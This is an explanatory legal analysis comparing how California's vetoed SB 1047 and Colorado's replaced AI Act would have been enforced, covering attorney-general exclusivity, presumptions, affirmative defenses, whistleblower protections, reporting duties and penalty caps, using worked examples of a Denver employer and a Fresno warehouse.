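# Enforcement, safe harbors and voluntary standards in California's SB 1047 and the Colorado AI Act

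## What the two bills required, and the legal terms used to compare them

In 2024 the legislatures of California and Colorado each passed a broad bill on artificial intelligence. California's bill, SB 1047, concerned catastrophes that the largest AI models might cause or help people cause. Colorado's, SB 24-205, usually known as the Colorado AI Act, concerned discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Both left enforcement to the state's attorney general, and both pointed companies toward technical standards that were otherwise voluntary. The bills differed in what a company would have gained in court by following such a standard.

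Neither bill came into operation. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, and Colorado replaced SB 24-205 before companies had to comply with it.

### What SB 1047 required

SB 1047 applied mainly to developers of "covered models", which the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined as models that took more than 10^26 computing operations, and more than $100 million of computing power, to train. A company that further trained an existing covered model also became a developer if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. From 2027, a state agency would have set new thresholds for computing power. Operators of very large computing clusters had fewer duties, which included checking the identity of customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model.

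SB 1047 aimed to prevent "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. It also covered harm on that scale from a model acting with little human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would be a serious enough crime, and other harms of comparable gravity. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

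Before training a model, the developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down completely, and adopt a written safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for risks of critical harm and when it would order a shutdown, specifically enough for an outsider to check compliance. The developer had to publish the protocol with limited redactions and show the attorney general the full version on request. Before release, it had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, keep records that would let others repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. From January 1, 2026, it had to hire an independent auditor every year. A senior officer had to sign an annual statement of compliance, and the developer had 72 hours to tell the attorney general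 about a safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers adjusted in training that determine how the model behaves).

In addition to these procedures, SB 1047 prohibited a developer from releasing a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The developer also could not use such a model itself, except for training, evaluation and legal compliance. A developer with a published protocol and a clean audit could still have broken the law by releasing a model that posed such a risk.

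### What the Colorado AI Act required

SB 24-205 would have reached far more businesses than SB 1047, because it covered companies that use AI as well as those that build it, and it had no threshold for a model's size or cost. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defined a "developer" as a person doing business in Colorado who built or substantially modified an AI system, and a "deployer" as a person doing business there who used a high-risk system. A system was high-risk if it made a "consequential decision" or was a substantial factor in making one. Consequential decisions were those that affected a Colorado resident's access to education, employment, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services, or the price and terms of them.

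The Colorado AI Act required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination". The act defined this as unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavors people because of their age, race, sex, disability or another protected trait. Developers also had to give deployers documentation on a system's training data, limitations and testing. They had to notify the attorney general and known deployers within 90 days of learning that a system had caused, or had probably caused, such discrimination.

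A deployer had to run a risk management program and, at least once a year, complete an impact assessment, a written analysis of the system's purpose, data, performance and discrimination risks. Before a decision about someone, it had to tell them that it was using the system. If the decision went against them, it had to give them the main reasons, a chance to correct wrong personal data, and an appeal, with human review where technically feasible. Deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees could skip the program and the impact assessment if they met several conditions, including not training the system on their own data.

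The risk program had to be reasonable in light of a recognized framework, and the act named two. The NIST AI RMF is a voluntary guide to identifying and managing AI risks, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the US Department of Commerce. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for the management system through which an organization governs its use of AI, and outside auditors can certify that an organization meets it.

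### What happened to the two bills

Colorado acted first. The state Senate passed SB 24-205 on May 3, 2024. On May 8, the House passed an amended version and the Senate agreed to the changes, and Governor Jared Polis signed the bill on May 17, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official bill page, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The bill gave companies until February 1, 2026 to comply.

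The California Assembly passed SB 1047 on August 28, 2024, and the Senate gave final approval the next day. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill singled out models by their cost and size, regardless of what people used them for.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004* (2025), passed in a special session in August 2025, delayed the start date of Colorado's law to June 30, 2026. Polis signed the delay on August 28, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Law Delay Keeps Employers Guessing What's Ahead* (2025). The following spring, while a lawsuit by the AI company xAI was pending, the legislature replaced the act with SB 26-189. The bill won final approval on May 12, 2026, and Polis signed it on May 14, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*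 (2026). The new law drops the general duty of reasonable care and focuses on documentation, notices and human review.

The first section of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) repeals and replaces the 2024 provisions, but the bill's last pages postpone most of the new act, apparently including that section, until January 1, 2027. Read literally, the old duties would have taken effect on June 30, 2026 and lasted about six months. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) nonetheless concluded that the 2024 act "will not take effect".

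No one brought a case under either bill, so any account of how a court would have applied them, including the example below, is an interpretation based on their text and ordinary legal rules.

### The legal terms, in one example

Suppose a Denver employer with 300 staff uses software that scores job applications and rejects the lowest-scoring ones before anyone reads them. Over a year, the software rejects applicants over 50 far more often than younger applicants with similar records. Under the Colorado AI Act, the employer is a deployer, the software company is a developer, and the software is a high-risk system.

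A *private right of action* allows an injured person, not only the government, to sue over a violation of a statute. The Colorado AI Act gave the rejected applicants no such right. They could complain to the attorney general, who could sue the employer. They could also bring their own claims under older discrimination law, which the act left in place.

*Reasonable care* is the conduct expected of a careful party in the same circumstances. The skewed results alone would not prove that the employer had broken this duty. The attorney general would have to show that a careful employer would have foreseen the problem and done more about it, perhaps by comparing rejection rates by age before relying on the scores. SB 1047 applied the same standard to a different danger, requiring developers to take reasonable care not to produce a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The standard's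 weakness for companies is that nobody can be sure in advance how much care is enough. A legislature can offer more certainty through the protections below, which differ greatly in how much they provide.

Comparing the bills requires the concept of the *burden of proof*, which determines who loses when the evidence is unclear. The Colorado Judicial Branch's *Evidence*, a chapter of the state's model instructions for civil juries, puts the burden on the plaintiff for each claim and on the defendant for each affirmative defense. The usual standard is a "preponderance of the evidence", meaning that a fact is more probably true than not. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the party with the burden loses on that point. The *burden of production* is lighter and requires a party only to present enough evidence on a point for the court to take it seriously.

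In a fuller version of the example, the Denver employer ran the required risk program, completed its impact assessments and sent all its notices. But in March the software company warned it by email that the scoring gave lower scores to applicants with long work histories. The employer says that its internal review caught the problem and that it corrected the setting in June. Its records are poor, and the evidence on whether the correction worked is evenly balanced.

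#### Under a rebuttable presumption

A *rebuttable presumption* is a conclusion that a court must draw once a party shows certain facts, unless the other side offers evidence against it. The Colorado AI Act contained one for suits by the attorney general, in which a deployer that had met the act's specific duties was presumed to have used reasonable care.

The employer would therefore start by proving that it had run the program, done the assessments and sent the notices. If the attorney general had no evidence of carelessness, the court would treat reasonable care as established. But the attorney general has the March email, which removes the presumption under Colorado's general rule of evidence. The judge or jury may still infer from the employer's compliance that it was careful, but they weigh that inference with the other evidence, including the email.

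The presumption does not shift the burden of proof. The leading case is the Colorado Supreme Court's *Chapman v. Harner* (2014), in which a widow sued a doctor after her husband died within hours of an angiogram. She relied on a presumption of negligence, and the court held that it required the doctor to produce evidence but left the burden of proof with her throughout. The Colorado Judicial Branch notes that the court has not decided whether this approach applies to every other presumption, although the court's opinions use broad language.

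In the Denver case the attorney general is the plaintiff and so has the burden of proof. If the evidence of carelessness were evenly balanced, the employer would win. It might well have won without the presumption too, since the attorney general needed evidence of carelessness anyway. Some Colorado statutes create stronger presumptions that shift the burden of proof itself, but one of those would hardly have helped the employer, because the attorney general already had the burden.

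#### Under an affirmative defense

An *affirmative defense* is a set of facts that defeats a claim even if the violation occurred, and the defendant has to prove them. The Colorado AI Act also included one for companies that corrected their own violations after discovering them through user feedback, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the system fail) or an internal review. The company had to be otherwise in compliance with the NIST AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001, or with a comparable framework.

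If the attorney general proves a violation, the employer must show that the June correction more likely than not worked. Because the employer's records are poor, the evidence is evenly balanced and this defense fails, although the same uncertainty would help the employer on the question of care. With good records and proof that it followed the named standards, the employer would escape liability despite the violation and the email.

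#### Under a safe harbor

In the strict sense, a *safe harbor* is a rule that treats specified conduct as lawful whatever the contrary evidence, though people often use the term loosely for any legal protection that a company earns by good conduct. If the Colorado AI Act had declared that every employer with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate complied with the act, a certified Denver employer would have needed only to produce its certificate, and the email and the June correction would have been irrelevant.

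The act had no such rule for employers in general, but it had similar ones for insurance and banking. An insurer was "in full compliance" with the act if it was subject to Colorado's separate law on insurers' use of consumer data and algorithms. Banks and credit unions had similar protection if their regulators examined them under AI rules that were at least as strict as the act's and required regular audits for discrimination. A company that claimed one of these exemptions had to show that it qualified.

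Read literally, the insurance clause would have protected a Denver insurance company that used the same hiring software, rejected the same applicants and ignored the same email, even though the separate law is about insurance, not hiring. SB 26-189 closes that gap by protecting insurers only "in the practice of insurance" and expressly leaving their hiring tools under the new law.

#### Under SB 1047

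SB 1047 gave developers none of these protections for their main duties. On a secondary duty, informing employees of their whistleblower rights, a developer was presumed to have complied if it posted notices of those rights or sent them out every year. On reasonable care, the bill listed four considerations for the court that were "relevant but not conclusive": the quality of the developer's safety and security protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer investigated and managed the risks.

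Under a rule like that, the Denver employer could have offered its risk program and impact assessments as evidence of care. The court would have weighed them against the March email and could have found the employer careless even if every document was in order.

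## Who could enforce the bills, and why individuals could not sue

Both bills authorized the state attorney general to sue companies that breached their duty of reasonable care. Colorado's legislature made that authority exclusive and expressly barred private suits. California's legislature left private suits to general state law, which would have blocked direct suits by injured people but probably allowed some indirect ones.

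### Colorado's express exclusion

Section 6-1-1706 of the Colorado AI Act gave the attorney general "exclusive authority" to enforce the act, "notwithstanding section 6-1-103". Section 6-1-103 is part of the Colorado Consumer Protection Act, the state's general law against deceptive business practices, to which the legislature added the AI provisions. It normally makes district attorneys, the elected local prosecutors, responsible for enforcement alongside the attorney general, but the "notwithstanding" clause made an exception for the AI provisions. Denver's district attorney could have referred the employer in the earlier example to the attorney general, but could not have sued it under the AI act.

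The *Final Fiscal Note* (2024) from Colorado Legislative Council Staff still listed district attorneys as enforcers, apparently a leftover from an earlier version of the bill, but the enacted text controls.

The AI act classed every violation as a deceptive trade practice, and the Consumer Protection Act lets people injured by such practices sue in their own name. Without subsection (6), a rejected job applicant could readily have argued that she had the same right. Under that subsection, the AI act "does not provide the basis for" a private right of action, whether for violations of the act itself "or any other law". The last phrase is awkward, but it is probably meant to stop people from suing over a breach of the AI act, such as a missing impact assessment, under some other statute or ordinary negligence law.

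### Why California courts would probably have refused direct suits

Section 22606 of SB 1047 provided that the attorney general "may bring a civil action" for a violation. It did not describe that power as exclusive or rule out suits by anyone else. Most people nonetheless understood the attorney general to be the only enforcer. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reported that only the attorney general could pursue penalties. The office of state Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, likewise named the attorney general as the official who could hold developers accountable.

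That understanding was almost certainly right about direct suits, because a California statute that forbids something does not automatically let the victims sue. The leading case is *Lu v. Hawaiian Gardens Casino* (2010). Louie Lu, a card dealer, challenged a casino's rule that dealers hand over 15 to 20 percent of their tips for other staff. Under the state's Labor Code, a tip is "the sole property" of the employee who receives it. Two appeals courts had disagreed over whether employees could sue under that section, and the California Supreme Court held that they could not.

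A court applying *Lu* begins with the text. In *Mayron v. Google LLC*, a later appeals court repeated that the text must create a private right in "clear, understandable, unmistakable terms". If the text leaves doubt, the court turns to the legislative history. A detailed system of official enforcement counts against a private right. The law firm Severson describes a 2018 appeal over a law requiring car repair shops to give written estimates. The court found that customers had no right to sue under it, partly because the legislature had set up comprehensive enforcement by regulators.

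Parts of SB 1047 could be read as hinting at a private right to sue. Section 22606 voided any contract term that tried to "waive, preclude, or burden" the enforcement of liability for a violation. Customers cannot sign away the attorney general's claims, so a ban on waivers makes most sense if customers have claims of their own. An early version of the bill also called for a new state body to draft model jury instructions for suits by people injured by a covered model, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis for an April hearing.

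Neither the contract clause nor the jury instructions come close to giving individuals a right to sue in unmistakable terms. The contract clause also voided terms that shifted a developer's liability onto its customers, which would have been useful even if only the attorney general could sue. The jury instructions could have been meant for ordinary negligence cases. The bill expressly let one group, employees, go to court, and a legislature that spelled out that narrow right probably did not leave judges to infer a much broader one. California lawmakers know how to write a broader right. A California Legislature analysis of AB 2047, a later bill on 3D-printed firearms, lists private individuals among those who could enforce it, along with the attorney general and local government lawyers.

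### Borrowing a violation through the Unfair Competition Law

California's Unfair Competition Law offered a way around the problem. It prohibits any "unlawful" business practice, and courts count a violation of almost any other law as unlawful, an approach lawyers call borrowing. In the California Supreme Court case *Arias v. Super. Ct*, for example, a dairy worker used the Unfair Competition Law to sue over labor law violations.

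The borrowed law does not need its own private right of action. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the California Supreme Court let bank customers borrow a federal disclosure law even though Congress had repealed the private right to sue under it. A legislature can prevent borrowing, but it must do so clearly. California's Consumer Privacy Act does this by stating that most of its provisions cannot serve as the basis for a private right of action under any other law. Colorado's AI act uses nearly the same wording.

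SB 1047 had no such clause. Section 22608 instead made the bill's duties "cumulative" with those under other laws and preserved existing rights and remedies. No court ever had to decide whether to allow borrowing, but one probably would have, because remedies under the Unfair Competition Law add to those in other statutes unless the legislature expressly provides otherwise. For the same reason, a developer's argument that the detailed list of remedies in section 22606 was meant to be complete looks weak.

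The gain for injured people would have been small. Since 2004 a private plaintiff has had to show a loss of money or property caused by the unlawful practice. The plaintiff can win an injunction (a court order to do or stop doing something) and restitution (the return of money the defendant took), but not damages. Someone who loses a business in a cyberattack has lost money, but the AI developer did not receive it and has nothing to return. A company would have had a better claim if it had paid for access to a model because it relied on a published safety protocol that the developer then ignored. To sue on behalf of other customers too, it would have had to meet the requirements for a class action, which the California Supreme Court applied to such suits in the dairy case.

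Borrowing would have mattered more to local prosecutors, because district attorneys and the city attorneys of the largest cities can sue under the Unfair Competition Law without showing any loss of their own, and can seek civil penalties. According to the law firm Steptoe, a recent amendment also lets prosecutors seek disgorgement of a company's profits from the unlawful practice, and the California Supreme Court had already allowed local prosecutors to seek relief for the whole state. A single county's district attorney could therefore have tried to enforce SB 1047 across California. Colorado's act ruled this out by giving the state attorney general "exclusive authority" to enforce it.

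### The employee's petition

SB 1047 expressly gave only whistleblowers a private route to enforcement. Section 22607 prohibited developers and their contractors from stopping employees from reporting concerns to the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner, the state official who enforces wage and workplace laws, and from retaliating against those who did. An employee needed reasonable cause to believe either that the developer was breaking its safety duties or that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The second ground applied even if the model was too small to be covered by the rest of the bill and the employer had broken no law. "Employee" included contractors, corporate officers and unpaid advisers who worked on the risks of covered models.

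An employee who suffered retaliation could petition a court for a temporary or preliminary injunction, for example an order to restore her job while the dispute continued. She could not use the petition to recover damages, or to make the developer fix the model. (Read literally, the clause covers only violations of "this subdivision", which contains no prohibitions. A court would almost certainly have treated that as a drafting slip and applied it to the prohibitions just above.)

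The bill also left in place California's general whistleblower law, which lets employees sue for damages. That law mainly protects reports of illegal conduct, so an engineer who reported a dangerous but lawful model might have been able to seek only an injunction.

The Labor Commissioner could receive these reports and, if it served the public interest, publish a complaint or pass it to the governor after removing confidential information. But section 22606 gave the commissioner no power to sue a developer over safety. If the attorney general declined to act on a warning, publicity was the main alternative. Colorado's act had no whistleblower provision.

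### What injured people could still do

Both bills left existing legal claims intact. Colorado's section 6-1-1706(5) preserved every "right, claim, remedy, presumption, or defense" available under other law. In California, section 22606(e) provided that the enforcement section did not limit other laws, and section 22608 preserved existing remedies. Individuals could therefore still sue under other laws over the same events, and the bills would have given them better evidence.

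#### A rejected applicant in Denver

A 56-year-old applicant whom the Denver employer's software rejected could bring a claim under the federal Age Discrimination in Employment Act or the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act. She would first have to file a charge with the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission or the Colorado Civil Rights Division, generally within 300 days. She could go to court only after the agency had finished or had been given time to act.

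She would then have to prove discrimination, and showing that the employer ran a poor risk program would not by itself do that. If an email showed that managers wanted younger staff, she could claim deliberate bias. More likely, she would have only statistics showing that the software rejected older people more often. Federal law on claims based on such statistics is unsettled. In *Villarreal v. R.J. Reynolds* (2016) and *Kleber v. CareFusion* (2019), two federal appeals courts ruled that job applicants, unlike existing employees, cannot win an age case on unequal results alone, but neither ruling binds courts in Colorado.

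The Colorado AI Act would have helped an applicant suing an employer mainly by giving her evidence. Its notices would have alerted her to the software, and the employer's statement of reasons had to include what data the software had processed and where the data came from. Without these disclosures, many applicants would never learn that they had grounds to sue. The employer also had to keep its impact assessments for at least three years after it stopped using the system. The act exempted copies held by the attorney general from public records requests, but it did not prevent the applicant from demanding the originals from the employer during a lawsuit.

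Subsection (5) limited the presumption of reasonable care and the defense for corrected violations to suits by the attorney general. An employer could not have used either one against a job applicant who sued under another law, and it could have lost that suit even if it had fully satisfied the state.

The replacement law preserves liability under the older Anti-Discrimination Act. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 26-189 Fiscal Note* (2026) explains that both developers and deployers can be liable under that act, although a developer is not liable for uses it did not intend, advertise or contract for.

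#### A warehouse after a cyberattack in California

Suppose SB 1047 had become law and criminals used a covered model to attack a California power company. The blackout caused $700 million of damage, and a warehouse in Fresno lost $2 million of frozen food. The developer had skipped tests that its own safety protocol required.

The warehouse could not sue under SB 1047, but it could sue the developer for negligence. The California Senate Judiciary Committee noted in its analysis that the state's Civil Code already makes people responsible for injuries they cause through lack of ordinary care. The warehouse would have to prove that the developer owed it a duty of care and was careless, and that the carelessness caused the loss.

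Such a lawsuit would be difficult. Courts hesitate to hold one party responsible for another's crimes, though less so when the first party's own conduct created the danger. The developer would argue that the criminals could have done the same harm with other tools. A shop could seek compensation for spoiled food, which is property damage, but it would probably recover nothing if it had only lost a week's trade, because in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019) the California Supreme Court rejected negligence claims by businesses for purely financial losses from an industrial accident.

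SB 1047 would have helped the warehouse prove its case by requiring developers to publish a safety protocol, keep test records and take reasonable care to make harm traceable to the model that caused it. The warehouse could also have relied on *negligence per se*. Under this rule in California's Evidence Code, a court presumes carelessness if the defendant broke a law, the violation caused the injury, and the law was meant to protect people like the plaintiff from that kind of harm. The warehouse would not have needed a private right of action, because its claim would still have been for negligence.

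Negligence per se, the rule that violating a statute can itself prove carelessness, would have worked best for SB 1047's specific duties, such as following the safety protocol as written. It would have added almost nothing for the general duty of reasonable care, since a plaintiff who proves a breach of that duty has already proved carelessness.

After the veto, victims of such an attack could still bring the negligence claim, but without the additional evidence SB 1047 would have provided. SB 53, the narrower successor California enacted in 2025, requires large developers to disclose their safety protocols, but Wiener's office stressed that the law creates no new liability for harms caused by AI.

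### The case for a single enforcer

Supporters of a single enforcer want one office to decide what counts as reasonable care. California has 58 district attorneys and Colorado has more than twenty. If each of them could sue, and individuals could too, companies might face conflicting demands about how much testing was enough. Colorado's attorney general could also write rules under the act, and so could explain the duties before enforcing them.

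Business groups worry most about class actions, in which one plaintiff sues on behalf of thousands. During the session that produced SB 1047, the California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 2552, a bill restricting certain rat poisons, because it thought the bill's private right of action would encourage frivolous suits. CalChamber (2024) reports that the Chamber dropped its opposition after an amendment removed that right, though the restrictions remained.

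Industry usually cites Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 as a warning against letting individuals sue. The act requires companies to get written consent before they collect fingerprints or face scans, and it lets people sue for $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one. In 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that plaintiffs did not have to show actual harm. In 2023 it ruled that every scan could count as a separate violation. The defendant in that case, the hamburger chain White Castle, estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion to as many as 9,500 workers who had used fingerprints to log in to a company computer system. Illinois changed the law in August 2024 so that each person can recover only once for repeated scans by the same company.

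The Illinois experience is a good argument against fixed payments for every technical violation, but a weaker one against private suits in general. The sums were enormous because plaintiffs could claim a set amount for each of millions of scans without proving injury. Colorado or California could have let people sue only for losses they could prove. That would still have led to more lawsuits, and some companies would have settled weak cases to avoid the expense, but not on the scale White Castle feared.

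### Limited staff and other objections

Colorado made its attorney general the sole enforcer of the AI Act but budgeted for no additional staff to enforce it. In its 2024 estimate, Colorado Legislative Council Staff expected the attorney general's department to handle AI complaints within its existing budget, choosing cases "as necessary" from all the consumer complaints it received. Legislative Council Staff assumed that companies would obey the law and that few cases would reach court.

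Later budgets added no dedicated money for enforcement. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 25B-004 Fiscal Note* (2025) reports that the only dedicated money any state agency had received for the act paid for half a position in the court system, to help the probation service comply with the law as a user of software. The 2026 replacement gave the attorney general's department $46,190, enough for 0.4 of a lawyer's position for one year. Shortly before the bill passed, Colorado Legislative Council Staff explained that this money was for writing rules and that the department would again fit enforcement into its existing workload.

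The closest comparison for California is SB 53, which also relies on the attorney general. A California Legislature analysis put the cost to the state Department of Justice, which the attorney general heads, at about $2 million a year for eight staff and outside consultants. The department said it could not absorb this cost without new funding. The eight staff would be a tiny fraction of the 6,185 positions the governor proposed for the department in 2025–26, according to the California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review (2025). Building broader AI expertise through a program in the department, as a separate bill, SB 69, proposed, would have needed 28 positions and $7 million a year, according to a department estimate in another California Legislature analysis.

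A more ambitious system would cost even more. California's Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises the legislature on budgets, expected a proposal combining private lawsuits with a separate AI commission that had its own investigators to cost tens of millions of dollars a year. Fees and penalties would cover most of that.

Eight specialists might have been enough to enforce SB 1047. The bill would have covered only a handful of developers at first, and their mandatory filings would have given the attorney general much of the evidence. Colorado's act would have taken much more work to enforce, because it covered far more businesses and most of the evidence would have stayed in company files until someone asked for it. The state would have been unlikely to notice if a small landlord had unfairly rejected an applicant.

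Some supporters of SB 1047 presented the attorney general's lack of capacity as reassuring. Kagan, a representative of one of the bill's sponsors, told Bloomberg Law that this was "extremely light-touch enforcement", because the attorney general could pursue only extraordinarily important cases. That is a fair description for a law aimed at catastrophes, but in Colorado the same selectivity would have left the ordinary cases the act was written for with no one to pursue them.

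Discretion also creates a political problem, because an elected attorney general may have reasons to pursue or avoid a case against a major employer. Neither bill required the attorney general to act on a complaint or explain a refusal. TechEquity, a group that campaigns on the effects of technology, wanted private individuals as well as regulators to be able to hold AI companies accountable. A June 2024 California Assembly committee analysis quoted that principle, but SB 1047's final text adopted it only for whistleblowers.

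Injured people also had no control over compensation. Colorado's attorney general could have asked a court to compensate them under the Consumer Protection Act, but injured people could not have asked the court themselves. The early version of SB 1047 provided for damages "to persons aggrieved", in the words of the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The final version let the attorney general recover "monetary damages" but did not specify who would receive them.

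Relying on one enforcer also means that a single court order can stop all enforcement. On April 27, 2026, in the lawsuit brought by xAI, a federal court ordered Colorado's attorney general not to begin enforcing SB 24-205, or any law amending it, until the attorney general had finished rulemaking and the court had issued its ruling. Nobody else could bring a case under the act in the meantime. Colorado Legislative Council Staff warned legislators that the timing of enforcement under the replacement law would also depend on the courts.

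## What could trigger a case, and what a violation could cost

Both bills required companies to send information to the state so that the attorney general could learn of violations. SB 1047 would have required regular filings from a few developers, while under the Colorado act a company would have sent information mainly when it found discrimination in its own system or when the attorney general asked for documents.

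### What developers would have sent to California

The California Legislature's final text would have required a developer to send the attorney general, before training began, the same redacted copy of its safety and security protocol that it published. The developer could redact only what was reasonably necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information. After a material change, it had 30 days to send a new version. From 2026, it also had to publish and send a redacted copy of each annual audit report, which had to identify any violations the auditor found. The attorney general could ask for the unredacted versions of both the protocol and the audit reports.

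The annual statement of compliance required by SB 1047 had to assess what critical harms the model might cause and the risk that the protocol would fail to prevent them even if everyone followed it. It also had to explain how the signing officer had checked compliance. The developer had to file the first statement within 30 days after releasing the model or putting it to its own use, so the state would have received the assessment after the release. SB 1047 did not require a developer to announce a release in advance or ask permission for one.

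Safety incidents had a much shorter deadline of 72 hours, starting when the developer learned of an incident or learned enough to reasonably believe one had happened. Reportable incidents included theft or leaks of a model's weights, a model acting on its own without a user's request, and a critical failure of the controls on a model. But an event counted only if it "demonstrably" increased the risk of a critical harm, and the developer would have been the first to judge whether it did.

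The attorney general had no express right to demand the developer's test records. The developer had to keep them for five years after it withdrew the model, and the auditor could see them. In the blackout example, the developer skipped tests that its own protocol required, and the audit report would probably have been the state's best chance of finding out before the attack. Operators of large computing clusters, by contrast, had to keep records of their customer checks for seven years and hand them over on request.

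### What companies would have sent to Colorado

The Colorado General Assembly gave deployers 90 days to notify the attorney general after discovering that a system "has caused" algorithmic discrimination. Developers had to report sooner because their deadline also ran from test results showing that a system had probably discriminated, or from a credible report by a deployer. A deployer that only suspected discrimination did not have to tell the state, but it did have to review each system every year to make sure the system was not discriminating.

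The Denver employer could have disputed when its 90 days began. If the software company's March email counted as a discovery, the notice was due by the end of June. If the employer discovered the discrimination only through its internal review in June, it had until September. The employer would say that the email described a pattern in the scores, not discrimination. It would also have had a reason to delay reaching a conclusion, because the act defined algorithmic discrimination as *unlawful* treatment or impact, so sending the notice would have come close to admitting that it had broken the law. The notice would not have settled the case, since the attorney general still had to show a lack of reasonable care, but failing to send a required notice was itself a violation.

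The attorney general could also demand documents without first having evidence of a violation. Within 90 days, a developer had to produce the documentation it prepared for deployers, and a deployer had to produce its risk management policy, impact assessments and related records. The act let companies leave trade secrets out of their discrimination notices but, read literally, not out of documents the attorney general demanded, though they could mark the material as secret.

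This system would have worked best against a company that the attorney general already had reason to examine. A deployer that never looked for discrimination would have had nothing to report, and the attorney general would have learned of its neglect only if someone complained or if the office happened to ask for its records.

### Whether California had to wait for harm

Commentators often described SB 1047 as letting the state act only after something went wrong. Tech Policy Press, an online publication, reported that the attorney general could sue a developer only after a model caused harm. Brookings, a think tank, wrote that a critical harm had to be imminent or have already occurred. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, wrote that even an injunction was available only after an event.

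Section 22606 contradicts all three. It allows a civil action "for a violation of this chapter", without mentioning harm. Only one of the remedies it lists, the main penalty for developers, requires that the violation caused death, bodily harm, harm to property or theft, or constituted "an imminent risk or threat to public safety". Injunctions and declaratory relief, meaning a ruling on whether the developer is breaking the law, have no such condition. *Guide to SB 1047*, by the blogger thezvi, drew the same distinction, linking fines to harm and injunctions to a lack of reasonable care.

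Even for penalties, the harm did not have to be critical. One injury or one damaged building caused by the violation would have been enough. The phrase "imminent risk or threat to public safety" could also be read more broadly than most summaries assumed, because "imminent" might describe only the risk. The attorney general could then have argued that a serious but distant threat qualified. A developer would have replied that this reading made "imminent" almost pointless, and a court might well have agreed.

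The summaries more accurately described what would have happened in practice. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin explained the final changes on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. Calvin wrote that injunctions would follow existing California law, which allows them only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, a bar Calvin called "high but reachable".

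Suppose an audit report revealed that a developer was about to release a model without running its tests of whether the model could help with biological weapons. The attorney general could have asked a court to block the release until the developer ran them, and would have had a strong argument that mass casualties are an irreparable harm. An injunction against a developer that published its audit report six weeks late would have been much harder to get, because the state would have struggled to show any injury. The state might have obtained only a declaration that the developer was breaking the law.

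Legislators added the harm condition to the bill in August 2024, after industry objections. The same amendments removed explicit references to shutting down or deleting a model, but the final bill still allowed "any other relief that the court deems appropriate", so a court could have ordered a shutdown in an extreme case.

### What a developer could have owed in California

SB 1047 capped the penalty at a percentage of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. It measured that cost by average cloud prices at the time of training, so a developer that owned its chips could not lower the cap by citing lower internal costs. The formula left out salaries and the price of data.

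For a training run that cost $100 million, the ceiling was 10 percent, or $10 million, for a first violation and 30 percent, or $30 million, for any later one. A newly trained model was covered only if it cost more than $100 million, so these were roughly the lowest ceilings possible for such a model. For a $1 billion run, they would have been $100 million and $300 million.

The penalty ceilings are less certain for a company that further trained someone else's model. The bill referred to the computing power "used to train the covered model", which could mean only the company's own training or could also include the original training. If the company spent $20 million on computing power, the ceilings would have been $2 million and $6 million under the first reading, and several times higher under the second.

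SB 1047 set no overall limit on a developer's penalties. Three violations involving a $100 million model could have cost $10 million for the first and $30 million for each of the others, or $70 million in total. But the bill did not define what counted as a separate violation. If a developer skipped three tests before a single release, the attorney general could have claimed three violations, while the developer could have argued that there was one at most.

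The attack in the blackout example caused $700 million of damage. If this was the developer's first violation and its model cost $100 million to train, the maximum penalty would have been $10 million, or about 1.4 percent of the damage. To collect it, the attorney general would have had to prove that skipping the tests caused the harm, probably by showing that the tests would have exposed the danger and that a careful developer would then have changed its plans. If the attorney general had relied instead on an imminent threat to public safety, he or she would not have had to connect the missing tests to the blackout itself.

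Damages could have far exceeded the penalty because the bill did not cap them. It did not specify whose losses the state could recover, but if a court had let the attorney general claim the losses of everyone the blackout affected, the developer might have owed the full $700 million. Punitive damages were also possible, but the Civil Code requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. A developer would have risked them if it knew its model could disable a power grid and hid the test results, but not if it was merely careless. The attorney general could also have recovered legal fees and costs.

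The percentage formula would have given developers a strong reason not to repeat a violation and kept penalties significant for companies that spend billions on training. But the cost of training is a poor measure of danger. If two models were equally useful to an attacker but one cost half as much to train, its developer's maximum penalty would have been half as large. In the worst cases, deterrence would have depended mainly on the threat of damages.

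The formula also set no penalty for many failures. A developer that never hired an auditor, or never filed a statement of compliance, would have owed nothing unless the failure caused harm or threatened public safety. The attorney general could still have sought a court order and the state's legal costs, and the developer would have had more trouble proving it had taken care if something later went wrong. A company that thought a catastrophe unlikely might have risked those consequences rather than pay for an audit.

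#### Auditors, computing clusters and whistleblowers

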